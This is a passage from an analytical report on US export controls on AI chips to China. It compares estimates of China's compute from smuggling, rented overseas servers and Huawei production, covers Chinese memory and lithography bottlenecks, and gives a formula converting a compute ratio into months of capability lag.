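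Enforcement seems to reduce smuggling, at least on particular routes. After Malaysia began requiring permits for AI chip exports, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours, though some of that trade may have moved elsewhere. Downing reports that the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips has surged to $2.8 million, which is consistent with tighter supply but could also reflect stronger demand. Large cases continue to appear. In one, American authorities arrested a man accused of sending more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore (Popa, 2026, *US charges man with smuggling $300mn of AI servers to China*).

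### Rented chips

According to 80,000 Hours, four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives holding training data, because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the finished model.

ChinaTalk names remote access and smuggling as the main sources of uncertainty in its count, since outsiders can rarely see who is using a cloud company's chips. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King 2026) estimates how much compute was available for anyone to rent. It starts with the roughly 20 million H100e sold from 2022 to the end of 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services leaves about 16 million, and subtracting the compute set aside for American frontier developers leaves about 9 million. Chinese companies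 cannot have rented more than this, and they had to compete for it with customers everywhere else.

ChinaTalk used Epoch AI's data to count computing capacity at sites in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam whose tenants are probably Chinese. These sites added the equivalent of about 700,000 H100 chips between January and October 2026. Three data centres in Johor hold roughly 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites with links to Chinese tenants. This kind of count will miss smaller or less visible arrangements, and it may include some chips that Chinese companies don't use.

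ChinaTalk's latest model puts rented compute at about a fifth of China's total in November 2026. ChinaTalk's April estimate was more than a third, but it built a new model in between, so the lower figure doesn't mean that Chinese companies started renting less. IFP estimates the share at 24%, or about 1 million H100 equivalents.

IFP also projected that rented compute would grow to 2.8 million H100e by the end of 2027, out of a Chinese total of 8.8 million. It published this in October, before BIS restricted remote access, so the projection is best read as an estimate of what the new rule could prevent. If rented compute stayed at 1 million H100e and nothing replaced the lost growth, China's 2027 total would be about 7 million.

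Some suppliers began pulling back before the rule came out. Oracle reportedly had a deal to lease Tencent 100,000 chips for five years but, according to ChinaTalk, called it off in early November after American officials raised concerns. Nvidia is imposing a 51% non-Chinese quota on its overseas cloud partners, according to Downing. BIS had returned applications from ByteDance and Alibaba for H200s in Southeast Asia, and ChinaTalk calculates that those chips would have added about as much compute as China's entire rented pool.

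Stopping Chinese developers from renting chips abroad may lead to more smuggling. People in the industry told the Wall Street Journal that some small companies with only Chinese customers might find it more profitable to smuggle their chips into China than to look for new customers. The pool of rented chips is nearly twice as large as Epoch AI's median estimate of all chips smuggled through 2025, so smuggling even a modest share of it would noticeably increase the total.

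### Chinese-made chips

Chinese-made and rented chips account for most of ChinaTalk's April total. Subtracting its figures for the other three routes from that total implies a little under a million H100e for chips made in China. Epoch AI's numbers imply somewhat less, about 700,000 H100e by the end of 2025. This is the roughly 1.2 million H100e they imply China had obtained through legal imports and domestic production combined, minus 460,000 H100e of legal imports.

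IFP's shares for October 2026 imply that legal imports and Chinese-made chips together make up 54% of the total, or about 2.5 million H100e, twice Epoch AI's implied figure from ten months earlier. Domestic production and purchases of graphics cards have both added compute since then, but they may not explain the whole increase. IFP may also be counting chips that Epoch AI leaves out. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

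### Why the totals differ

| Estimate | Date | Total (millions of H100e) | Includes rented chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (implied) | end of 2025 | just under 2 | no |
| ChinaTalk, from supply | April 2026 | 2.8 (range 1.8 to 4.8) | yes |
| ChinaTalk, from demand | April 2026 | 2.8 (range 1.9 to 5.6) | yes, indirectly |
| IFP | October 2026 | 4.6 | yes |
| ChinaTalk's new model (implied) | November 2026 | about 6 | yes |

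The estimates differ partly because they have different dates, and Chinese companies are adding compute quickly. ChinaTalk calculated in April that these companies would need about 5 million H100e by the end of 2026 if their inference work doubled during the year. IFP's figure of 4.6 million in October is consistent with that.

The estimates also count different things. Epoch AI includes only chips physically in China. Adding a million rented H100e to its figure gives a total close to ChinaTalk's supply estimate for April. The figure of about 6 million follows from ChinaTalk's statements in November that the rented pool is about 1.2 million H100e and makes up a fifth of the total. ChinaTalk warns that these numbers are illustrative.

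ChinaTalk's estimate from demand depends on how busy the chips are. ChinaTalk's demand-side article of the same title adds up the work that Chinese AI services do, from chatbots to surveillance, and concludes that it would keep 237,000 H100e running all the time. The calculation then goes as follows:

- Chips that serve users are busy only about 55% of the time, so the work requires about 431,000 H100e.
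- Training requires another 128,000 or so, for a subtotal of 558,000.
- Only about 20% of all the chips that China has bought are in use at any moment, because others are in transit, in reserve or waiting for installation. Dividing 558,000 by 20% gives 2.8 million.

The total is 5.6 million if the share in the last step is 10%, and 1.9 million if it is 30%. The calculation also seems to allow for idle chips twice, because the 558,000 already includes chips that are idle between requests or training runs. The number in use at any moment is closer to 270,000, and dividing that by 20% gives about 1.4 million.

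The two ChinaTalk articles were compared only after both were finished, and their answers were surprisingly close. The match is weak evidence that either is right, because changing a single assumption greatly changes the demand figure. The supply estimate deserves more weight because part of it is based on recorded sales.

### What is usable at the frontier

Even an accurate total would be a poor guide to which models China can train, because a frontier training run needs thousands of fast chips in one place, with fast connections between them. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* compares two imaginary countries, each with computing power equal to that of 2 million H100 chips. One has about 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of the newest in a handful of large data centres. The other has about 7 million chips, but only 50,000 are the newest, and those are scattered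 over several sites. ChinaTalk argues that only the first country could train and serve the next generation of frontier models.

A Blackwell chip can be worth more than its H100e figure. Analysts usually calculate H100e from a chip's speed on 8-bit numbers, but Blackwells can also work with 4-bit numbers, which developers increasingly use and which roughly double the chips' speed. The usual calculation also leaves out memory bandwidth. Huawei's 910C moves 3.2 terabytes per second to and from its memory and Nvidia's B200 moves 8, so the Huawei chip spends more of its time waiting for data when it runs models for users.

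Chips exchange data with one another more slowly than with their own memory. Eight B200s can together exchange 64 terabytes per second with their memory but only 14.4 with one another. A developer who makes up for weak chips by using more of them has to send more data over these slower connections.

Jensen Huang argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that weaker chips are not much of an obstacle for China, because AI work can run on many chips in parallel. He said China could use four or ten times as many chips and power them with cheap energy. Adding chips does help, but four times as many will usually do less than four times the work, because each chip spends more time waiting for data from the others. China's chips also belong to several companies that compete fiercely, and ChinaTalk doubts that they would pool them.

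Huang's argument works better for inference, because answering users' questions doesn't require thousands of chips to work in sync. ChinaTalk describes the H20 as arguably better than the H100 for inference. A large stock of slower chips can therefore support popular services even if it can't train the next flagship model.

ChinaTalk's November model estimates the compute that Chinese developers could use for their most advanced models, counting only chips in clusters of more than 2,000. Rented chips make up about a third of this compute, compared with a fifth of total compute, because clusters in overseas data centres are much larger than clusters built from Chinese chips. The rented part comes to about 1.2 million H100e, roughly what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

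ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, that found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese developers. Chinese companies cannot buy Blackwells legally, so if DePue is right, these developers must have used rented or smuggled ones.

The American lead may also be larger in training compute than in compute overall. ServerNews reports an IFP estimate of a 16-fold American lead in training compute, while Epoch AI's count of all chips by location implies a lead of about 7-fold. The comparison is uncertain because 80,000 Hours applies the 16-fold figure to AI compute in general.

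Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* quotes the consultant Paul Triolo, who says Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily than other Chinese developers on chips rented in overseas data centres. These two companies have the most to lose if BIS refuses licences to the operators of those data centres.

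## Whether the controls speed up China's own chip industry

Many critics accept that the controls hold back Chinese AI developers today but argue that they help Chinese chipmakers, and so will weaken the American position in the long run. Nvidia used to dominate the Chinese market for AI chips. With Nvidia largely gone, Huawei and smaller Chinese firms can sell to customers who would otherwise have bought better chips.

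In April 2026 Jensen Huang called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). David Sacks made a similar argument when he was the White House's AI adviser. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire says the decision to allow H200 sales was partly due to worry about Huawei's rise. Three analysts at CSIS conclude that the controls' main effect has been to speed up China's adoption of its own chips and equipment, and that any American advantage may be short-lived.

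### How Nvidia's absence could help Huawei

The controls may speed up China's chip industry by giving Chinese buyers their own reason to switch to domestic chips, since a company that relies on Nvidia can lose its supply whenever Washington changes the rules. Beijing wanted Chinese firms to supply 70% of the country's chips by 2025, but they supplied about 30%, even after an estimated $150 billion of public money. CSIS argues that the controls brought Chinese demand into line with Chinese suppliers' plans, which decades of official pressure had failed to do.

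Chipmakers can spend revenue from customers on research and factories. Hindustan Times cites a Chinese broker's estimate that Huawei took a fifth of the Chinese market for AI processors in 2025, about double its share two years earlier. At least nine Chinese AI chipmakers have shipped or taken orders for more than 10,000 chips, according to CSIS. Several of them, including Huawei, have recently raised prices by 20% to 50%. Expensive memory was one reason, but the chipmakers would struggle to raise prices that much if customers could easily buy from Nvidia.

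Customers also help chipmakers find faults in their products. Developers write most AI software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature. Epoch AI says Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. In September 2026 DeepSeek announced that it was switching to Ascend, and ITPro's *Huawei is positioning itself as a viable alternative* points out that it had little choice. Alibaba expects to train more of its Qwen models on chips from its own subsidiary, T-Head. From each of these projects, the chipmaker will learn which bugs and bottlenecks to fix and what to change in its next design.

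This is probably the most convincing part of the argument, because a company can improve its software without advanced machines or scarce memory. Epoch AI thinks this feedback could help Huawei improve faster than its chips' specifications suggest, but says the process has barely begun. Chinese developers still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them.

The last step in the argument is that Huawei, having improved its chips at home, will sell them abroad and take Nvidia's other markets. For now, Huawei has few chips to spare for export. McGuire calculates that the 35,000 Nvidia chips the United States planned to sell to the United Arab Emirates in 2025 had half as much processing power as all the AI chips Huawei made in China that year.

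### Beijing keeps Nvidia out too

Huawei would keep much of its protection from Nvidia's competition if Washington lifted the controls, because Beijing also restricts Nvidia's sales. Beijing's campaign for chip self-sufficiency began years before the 2022 controls. In 2025, Chinese regulators banned imports of the H20 and another weakened Nvidia chip, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025).

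Chinese officials were also wary of the H200. Within days of Trump's decision to allow sales in December 2025, they held emergency meetings and discussed making buyers take a certain number of Chinese chips with each H200, according to Asia Financial's *China Firms Lobby For Nvidia's H200 But Local Chips Remain Key*. In January they told companies to pause purchases of the chip. A few days later they said they would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as for university laboratories (The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026)).

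Beijing relaxed this policy slightly in July to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" (Feng, 2026, *Game-changer?*). Officials reportedly planned to approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total, for training, and wanted companies to favour Chinese chips for inference. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China.

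Some H200s have reached China since the summer. For the three months to 25 October, Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China of Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites sources who said that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission. That many chips would normally cost well over $10 billion, so either the count is too high or Nvidia's figure leaves out most of those sales.

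McGuire wrote in December 2025 that Beijing's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a bargaining tactic to obtain better chips. Beijing then got access to a much better chip and still kept most of the supply out. The simpler explanation is that it really prefers Chinese suppliers, though it might be holding out for Blackwells. Fortune (2026) also describes a government plan to spend 2 trillion yuan (about $294 billion) on data centres over five years, with Chinese companies supplying at least 80% of core technologies such as chips.

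Beijing's restrictions support one part of the critics' argument. Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) reported concern in China that H200 imports could slow domestic progress. If that concern is justified, Nvidia's absence helps Huawei. But Washington can't end this protection from competition just by allowing sales, because Beijing can refuse imports it thinks would hurt Chinese chipmakers.

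### Why money does not remove the main limits

Revenue helps a chipmaker only if it can buy what it needs to make more and better chips. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) judges that shortages of AI chips and chipmaking equipment are hard for China to overcome even with massive state support.

The most important missing machine is the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanner. Scanners print with light, and shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 nanometres for the deep ultraviolet light in older scanners. Only ASML sells EUV scanners, and it does not ship them to China.

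SMIC, the state-backed foundry that makes Huawei's processors, has to print its finest layers with the older machines. It splits each layer's pattern into several coarser ones and prints them in turn. Each pass has to line up with the last to within a few nanometres. The extra passes take time, cost money and create more chances for defects, so fewer chips work. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites a Center for a New American Security estimate that 26% of SMIC's 7-nanometre chips are usable, compared with 90% at TSMC.

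SMIC also can't pack transistors as tightly as TSMC. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million on a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep roughly this twofold advantage through 2030.

Huawei could make up for low density with larger pieces of silicon, but those are more likely to contain a defect. If defects are spread randomly, then approximately:

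Share of working dies = e^(−defects per square millimetre × area)

A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer. In an example from Epoch AI, if 70% of the dies for a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone chip work, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work at the same defect density. The same calculation gives about 18% for dies the size of those in Huawei's 910C, and about 35% for the smaller dies in its successor, the Ascend 950.

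Huawei's 950 chip is less powerful than the older 910C, probably because Huawei chose a die size that SMIC can produce in quantity. TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's dies, which Huawei obtained by evading the controls, but Huawei needs SMIC to make far more of the 950's dies.

### Memory is the tightest limit now

SMIC can probably make more processors than Huawei can find high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for. SemiAnalysis estimates that SMIC can process 60,000 wafers a month on its advanced lines in 2026 and that Huawei's AI chips need at most 20,000 of them. Phone makers and other customers also need that capacity, but HBM is scarcer.

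To make HBM, manufacturers have to connect stacked layers through thousands of tiny vertical holes. A fault in any layer can ruin the stack. If each of eight layers had an 85% chance of coming out right, only 27% of the stacks would work.

CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary memory, has low yields on its more advanced HBM3 memory. *80% брака. Китайцы сами освоили выпуск передовой памяти HBM3* (2026), a Russian article based on Korean reporting, says that 25% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3 stacks work at first and about 70% of those pass the final tests, so only 18% to 21% of production is usable. Korean companies began shipping the same generation of memory in 2022.

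CXMT is also starting limited production of the next version, HBM3E. Its yield is 20% to 30%, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. One source said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 in tests.

CXMT made a net profit of $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so a shortage of cash can't explain these problems. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* finds that no Chinese company can yet make HBM in volume. CXMT needs better equipment, some of which it can't legally buy, and time to improve a difficult process.

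Until now Huawei has relied on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese firms bought about 13 million HBM stacks in the months before the US control on it took effect. Epoch AI expects them to use up this stockpile in 2026, after which Huawei will depend on Chinese HBM, smuggled HBM and slower substitutes.

### How much Huawei produces

McGuire and Epoch AI each compare Huawei's output with Nvidia's by multiplying the number of chips by the performance of each one.

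| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei chips | Nvidia chips | Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, middle case | 1 million | 6.75 million | under 3% |
| McGuire, aggressive case | 2 million | 6.75 million | about 4% |
| Epoch AI, middle estimate | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | just under 4% |
| Epoch AI, chips with Chinese HBM only | 240,000 | 5.9 million | about 0.5% |

McGuire's 4% rests on assumptions he considers very generous to Huawei. Epoch AI's middle estimate is almost the same, partly because Epoch expects Nvidia to make fewer chips. That estimate is 880,000 H100e for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia, and even the top of Epoch's range is only 6%.

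Half of the 1.5 million Huawei chips in Epoch AI's estimate use slower memory that CXMT can make in large quantities. These chips suit the first stage of inference, when a model reads the user's prompt, because that stage does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it fetches from memory. Another 510,000 chips use stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM, and only 240,000, or 16%, use Chinese HBM.

Epoch AI's forecast for 2028 breaks Nvidia's advantage over chips with Chinese HBM into two parts:

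Nvidia's advantage = ratio of usable HBM × ratio of compute per gigabyte of HBM

In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, so it can make almost 200 times as much compute. By 2028 the memory ratio should fall to 11 as the Chinese memory maker CXMT expands, but the ratio of compute per gigabyte should rise to 9 as Nvidia's chips improve. Nvidia would still make about 100 times as much compute as Huawei, which would make the equivalent of about 1 million H100s a year.

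Huawei could grow much faster after that. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. That would be less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but about a hundred times what Chinese HBM can support today. Critics' worries about the 2030s are better supported than the claim that Huawei is about to catch up.

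Huawei has also moved faster than its own timetable. It began mass-producing the first version of the Ascend 950 early this year, and a version with faster memory, the 950DT, was due in the last quarter. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* reports that the Ascend 960DT should arrive in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. It would process 8-bit numbers about as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, but with far faster memory. McGuire and IFP had both assumed that Huawei would have no chip to match the H200 until the end of 2027.

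One of the largest data centres in China, in Inner Mongolia, shows what Huawei has been able to deploy. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images and company disclosures to estimate how much computing equipment the site's cooling systems can support. It estimates that the present capacity is equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and will rise to 141,000 in early 2028.

Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports Epoch AI's finding that the Horinger site has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, and that China is constrained by chips, not electricity. Most of the chips at Horinger are 910Cs, and a teardown of that model found a TSMC processor and Korean memory. Much of the site's capacity may therefore come from foreign parts that Huawei can no longer easily get.

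### A larger share of a smaller market

According to Hindustan Times, the bank UBS expects Chinese firms to supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. In an earlier note, UBS expected China to reach about 90% self-sufficiency in chips by 2029. These forecasts and the estimates of Huawei's tiny share of world compute can both be right, because the forecasts cover only the chips used in China.

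Suppose Chinese firms make 4 units of compute in a year, China imports 6 and the world makes 100. Chinese firms then have 40% of their home market and 4% of world production. Three years later they make 9 units, China imports 1 and the world makes 450. Their share at home has risen to 90%, their share of world production has fallen to 2%, and China still gets only 10 units a year.

Chinese firms can therefore reach UBS's figure of 90% market share either by making many more chips or because Nvidia sells fewer. A rising share shows that they are replacing Nvidia, which matters for Nvidia's business and for Huawei's software, but Chinese developers could still be short of chips.

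### Controls on chips and controls on equipment

The critics' argument applies most directly to controls on finished chips, which remove Huawei's main competitor. Controls on chipmaking equipment, by contrast, hurt Huawei without removing a competitor. When ASML can't sell SMIC a scanner, Huawei's chips become slower, scarcer and more expensive.

Equipment controls protect Chinese toolmakers, such as Naura. CSIS puts these firms' share of the Chinese equipment market at 10% to 15% before the controls tightened, 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. They now supply 40% of the market for machines that etch wafers and deposit thin films. CSIS thinks most of the growth is in equipment for older kinds of chip. Chinese policy also contributes to the growth. Chipmakers building new factories in China must show that at least half of their equipment comes from Chinese suppliers, according to The Decoder's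 *Despite Trump's approval, China slows Nvidia chip imports to protect domestic industry*.

Progress has been much slower in lithography. CSIS cites reports that a laboratory in Shenzhen has built an EUV machine, partly from old ASML components. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

HBM is a harder case because the control hurts Huawei but protects CXMT. Huawei loses access to better memory and makes fewer AI chips. CXMT gains customers who will accept an expensive product from a supplier that has to discard or rework most of what it makes. Those early orders are valuable because manufacturers usually improve their yields with practice.

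The equipment controls have gaps too. American toolmakers received licences to supply CXMT while it was preparing to make its first HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule*. Huawei is working on LogicFolding, which stacks layers of processor circuits to fit in more transistors without printing smaller features. American controls cover some of the tools Huawei would need to stack three or more layers, but not most of the machines for bonding two. Huawei doesn't plan to use the technique in an AI chip until 2030.

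A government that accepted the critics' argument could allow chip sales to China but still block sales of chipmaking machines. Huawei would then have to compete with Nvidia and would still struggle to expand production. McGuire and IFP object that imported chips would add to China's computing power rather than replace Huawei's chips, because Huawei can't make enough to meet demand. McGuire calculates that 3 million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could produce domestically in any single year before 2028 or 2029.

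### What would show that sales slow Chinese chipmakers

The effect of US chip sales to China on Chinese chipmakers depends mainly on whether those chipmakers lack customers or parts. They currently seem to lack parts. Huawei admits that it can't meet domestic demand, and CNA reports that the price of an eight-chip H200 server in mainland China roughly tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000). While chips are this scarce, a company that buys an H200 will probably still buy any Huawei chips it can get. US sales would hurt Huawei more later, if it had enough memory and needed buyers.

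UBS estimates that Chinese firms' share of the home market rose from 10% in the first half of 2023 to 34% in the second half of 2024. Nvidia legally sold chips in China for almost all of that time, so its presence did not prevent the rise. But those chips were weakened versions, and customers knew that Washington might ban them as well, so the period is only a rough test of whether the controls speed up China's chip industry.

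A large and lasting reopening of the market would provide much better evidence. SemiAnalysis forecasts that CXMT's HBM production will grow from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. If Nvidia's sales slow Chinese chipmakers, the expected signs are that CXMT expands more slowly than this, Huawei cuts its prices or accumulates unsold chips, SMIC moves wafers from AI processors to other products, and developers assign fewer engineers to CANN. If none of this happened, the imported chips would have added to China's supply without slowing its chipmakers.

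Too few H200s have arrived in China to test whether the controls speed up its chip industry, especially as Beijing told their buyers to keep favouring Chinese chips for inference. Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the controls, may provide a larger test. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of them, with a combined list price of over $35 billion. If Beijing lets the cards in and the companies use them for inference, they will compete with Chinese chips for the work that Chinese chips do best.

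## How computing power turns into a lead in capability

The controls leave Chinese developers with far less compute than their American rivals. How much this sets back their models depends on what they would have done with the chips they can't get, and on how fast the whole field is improving. When progress is fast, a developer with a sixteenth of the leader's compute may be only about a year behind.

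### Three uses of compute

The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that developers need vast amounts of advanced computing power to train larger models, run more experiments and deploy more powerful systems. A shortage slows each of these activities in a different way.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives a simplified account of the large training run in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A developer builds a big computer, uses it to train a model to predict text, and then applies other techniques to draw out particular abilities. Engineers call the text-prediction stage pretraining and estimate its cost with a rule of thumb:

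Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. To make a prediction, the model does about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. If a model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, only that fraction counts.

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes 6 × 400 billion × 40 trillion operations, or about 9.6 × 10^25. At 40% of their peak 8-bit speed, 20,000 H100s would finish the run in about 70 days. A developer with 5,000 chips would need more than nine months, so it would probably train a smaller model on less text instead. With a sixteenth of the compute, a developer must cut both parameters and tokens to a quarter to keep them in proportion.

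Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek trained its R1 model with about 4 × 10^24 operations. R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token, so by the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, this corresponds to training on about 18 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's more speculative estimate for o1, the OpenAI model that popularized step-by-step reasoning, is ten times as high.

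Experiments take up most of the compute that AI developers pay for, according to Epoch AI. Researchers test changes to a model's design, data or training method on small models first, then on larger ones, because ideas that work at a small scale may fail at a larger one. A team with few chips tests fewer ideas, or skips the larger tests and takes more risk with the final training run. MiniMax and Zhipu, two of the smaller Chinese developers, use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, even though they can see what has worked for others.

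Developers use inference to produce training data as well as to serve paying customers. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, such as solving a maths problem or writing a piece of code. Software grades the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Each attempt is inference, and takes about two operations per parameter for every token the model writes. American developers now use more than half their computing power for techniques of this kind, up from 5% in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

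Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without any change to its pretraining. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared several models on an in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese summary of his article, gives the scores. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predict text almost equally well after pretraining, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than all three but scores 137, below o1 and o3.

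Models that reason at length use more chip time for each answer. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute* in January 2025, Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, gave the example of a reply that used to take one second but might now take ten, during which nobody else can use those chips. A developer short of inference chips therefore has to choose between serving customers and generating data for its next model. Because inference chips can generate training data, a chip such as the H20, which is mediocre for pretraining, can still help a Chinese developer train better models.

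In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Heim compares compute to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still make a flagship product, but not in large numbers or alongside a wide range of others. He expected the controls to harm any single training run less than everything else a developer needs compute for.

### From a compute ratio to a lag in months

A simple formula converts a shortage of compute into time. It uses effective compute, which counts a training method that is twice as efficient as twice the compute. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of g every year, and a follower has 1/R as much. The follower is then where the leader was when the leader had R times less. Going back t years divides the leader's effective compute by g^t, so g^t = R. Taking logarithms and converting to months gives:

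Lag in months = 12 × ln(R) / ln(g)

IFP estimates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports IFP's estimate that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. Putting a ratio of 16 and a lead of 13 months into the formula gives g = 16^(12/13), or about 13.

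That growth rate is plausible. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates the gain from better algorithms at about sixfold a year. Multiplying the two gives 15-fold growth a year, which implies a lag of 12.3 months.

If Chinese developers lost a third of their compute, roughly the share of their frontier-usable chips that they rent abroad, the ratio would rise from 16 to 24 and the lag from 13 months to 14.9, an increase of about two months. The increase would be the same if the ratio had started at 7 or at 30, because in the formula it depends on the proportion lost. Losing a fifth would add about one month.

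Errors in R also change the formula's result fairly little, which is useful given how uncertain the totals are. At 7 to 1, the ratio implied by Epoch AI's count of chips by location, the lag would be about nine months.

IFP seems to have calculated its 13-month estimate in two steps. ChinaTalk says the estimate is based on how capabilities have scaled with compute in the past, and Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, adds that IFP used the Epoch Capabilities Index. This suggests that IFP first worked out how many points a 16-fold increase in compute has added, then how long American developers have taken to gain that many points. The formula does the same thing in one step, provided that each doubling of effective compute adds a fixed number of points.

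The formula is also consistent with an estimate from 80,000 Hours, which says that distillation closes about half the gap and is like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. In the formula, quadrupling China's compute cuts a 16-fold disadvantage to a fourfold one, which halves the lag. This is true for any value of g, so the match supports the formula's logarithmic shape but is not evidence for or against a growth rate of 13.

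The formula assumes constant growth, but Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. At the earlier pace, a 16-fold advantage would have meant a lead of about two years.

It also assumes that both sides have equally good algorithms at any given time. The true lag will be longer if American companies keep their best methods secret, and shorter if Chinese companies can learn from American models. Epoch AI has measured an actual gap of seven months on average.

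The third assumption is that chips are interchangeable and that both countries use them equally well. In practice, China's chips are weaker and more scattered, so a ratio based on peak arithmetic speed probably understates China's disadvantage at the frontier.

Finally, the formula measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 defines the gap as the time one country takes to develop capabilities another already has, which depends on the follower's future growth. The two measures agree only if both countries' effective compute grows at the same rate. If China's grew eightfold a year, it would need 16 months to reach today's American level, rather than the 13 months the formula gives.

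### Why ChinaTalk's delay is longer

ChinaTalk has modelled the effect of the November 2026 rule on remote access, and its figures are several times larger than the formula's. It measures "months of compute delay", meaning how much later Chinese companies reach a given level of compute because of the rule.

For every 10 percentage points of China's rented compute that the rule stops, the model adds a bit more than a month of delay by the end of 2028. The share stopped depends on which data centres the rule covers, how many licences BIS approves, and how much compute leaks through intermediaries. ChinaTalk thinks the rule covers nearly all publicly visible rented frontier compute. Suppose it covers 95%, BIS approves a fifth of that, and a quarter of the remainder leaks. The rule would then stop 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 57%, and the delay would be a little over six months. Uncertainty about the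 share stopped explains about half the spread in ChinaTalk's results.

At the same rate, a rule that stopped all rented compute would cause a delay of more than ten months, whereas the formula gives two months for the loss of a third of China's compute. The estimates differ mainly because ChinaTalk leaves out algorithms. China's stock of chips grows much more slowly than its effective compute, so a given loss takes longer to make up when only chips are counted. IFP expected Chinese compute to almost double between October 2026 and the end of 2027. If it doubles every year, g is 2, and losing a third of it delays China by 12 × ln(1.5) / ln(2), or seven months.

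The rest of the difference probably comes from the date. IFP projected that rented compute would grow faster than China's total, so by the end of 2028 the rule would be removing more than a third of that total. With compute doubling every year, a ten-month delay corresponds to a loss of about 44%.

ChinaTalk warns that its model covers compute, not capability. It expects the capability gap to be narrower than the compute gap, because Chinese developers can distil American AI models or steal their parameters. They would still need chips to run the resulting models for large numbers of users.

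If export controls deprive Chinese developers of a third of their compute, their capability could fall behind by two to seven months, depending largely on where they get new algorithms. If they would still get the algorithms on the same schedule, from published papers or by copying, the delay is about two months. If they have to discover the algorithms themselves, and can do so only as fast as their chips allow, both their algorithms and their compute fall seven months behind schedule.

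### Whether algorithms matter more than compute

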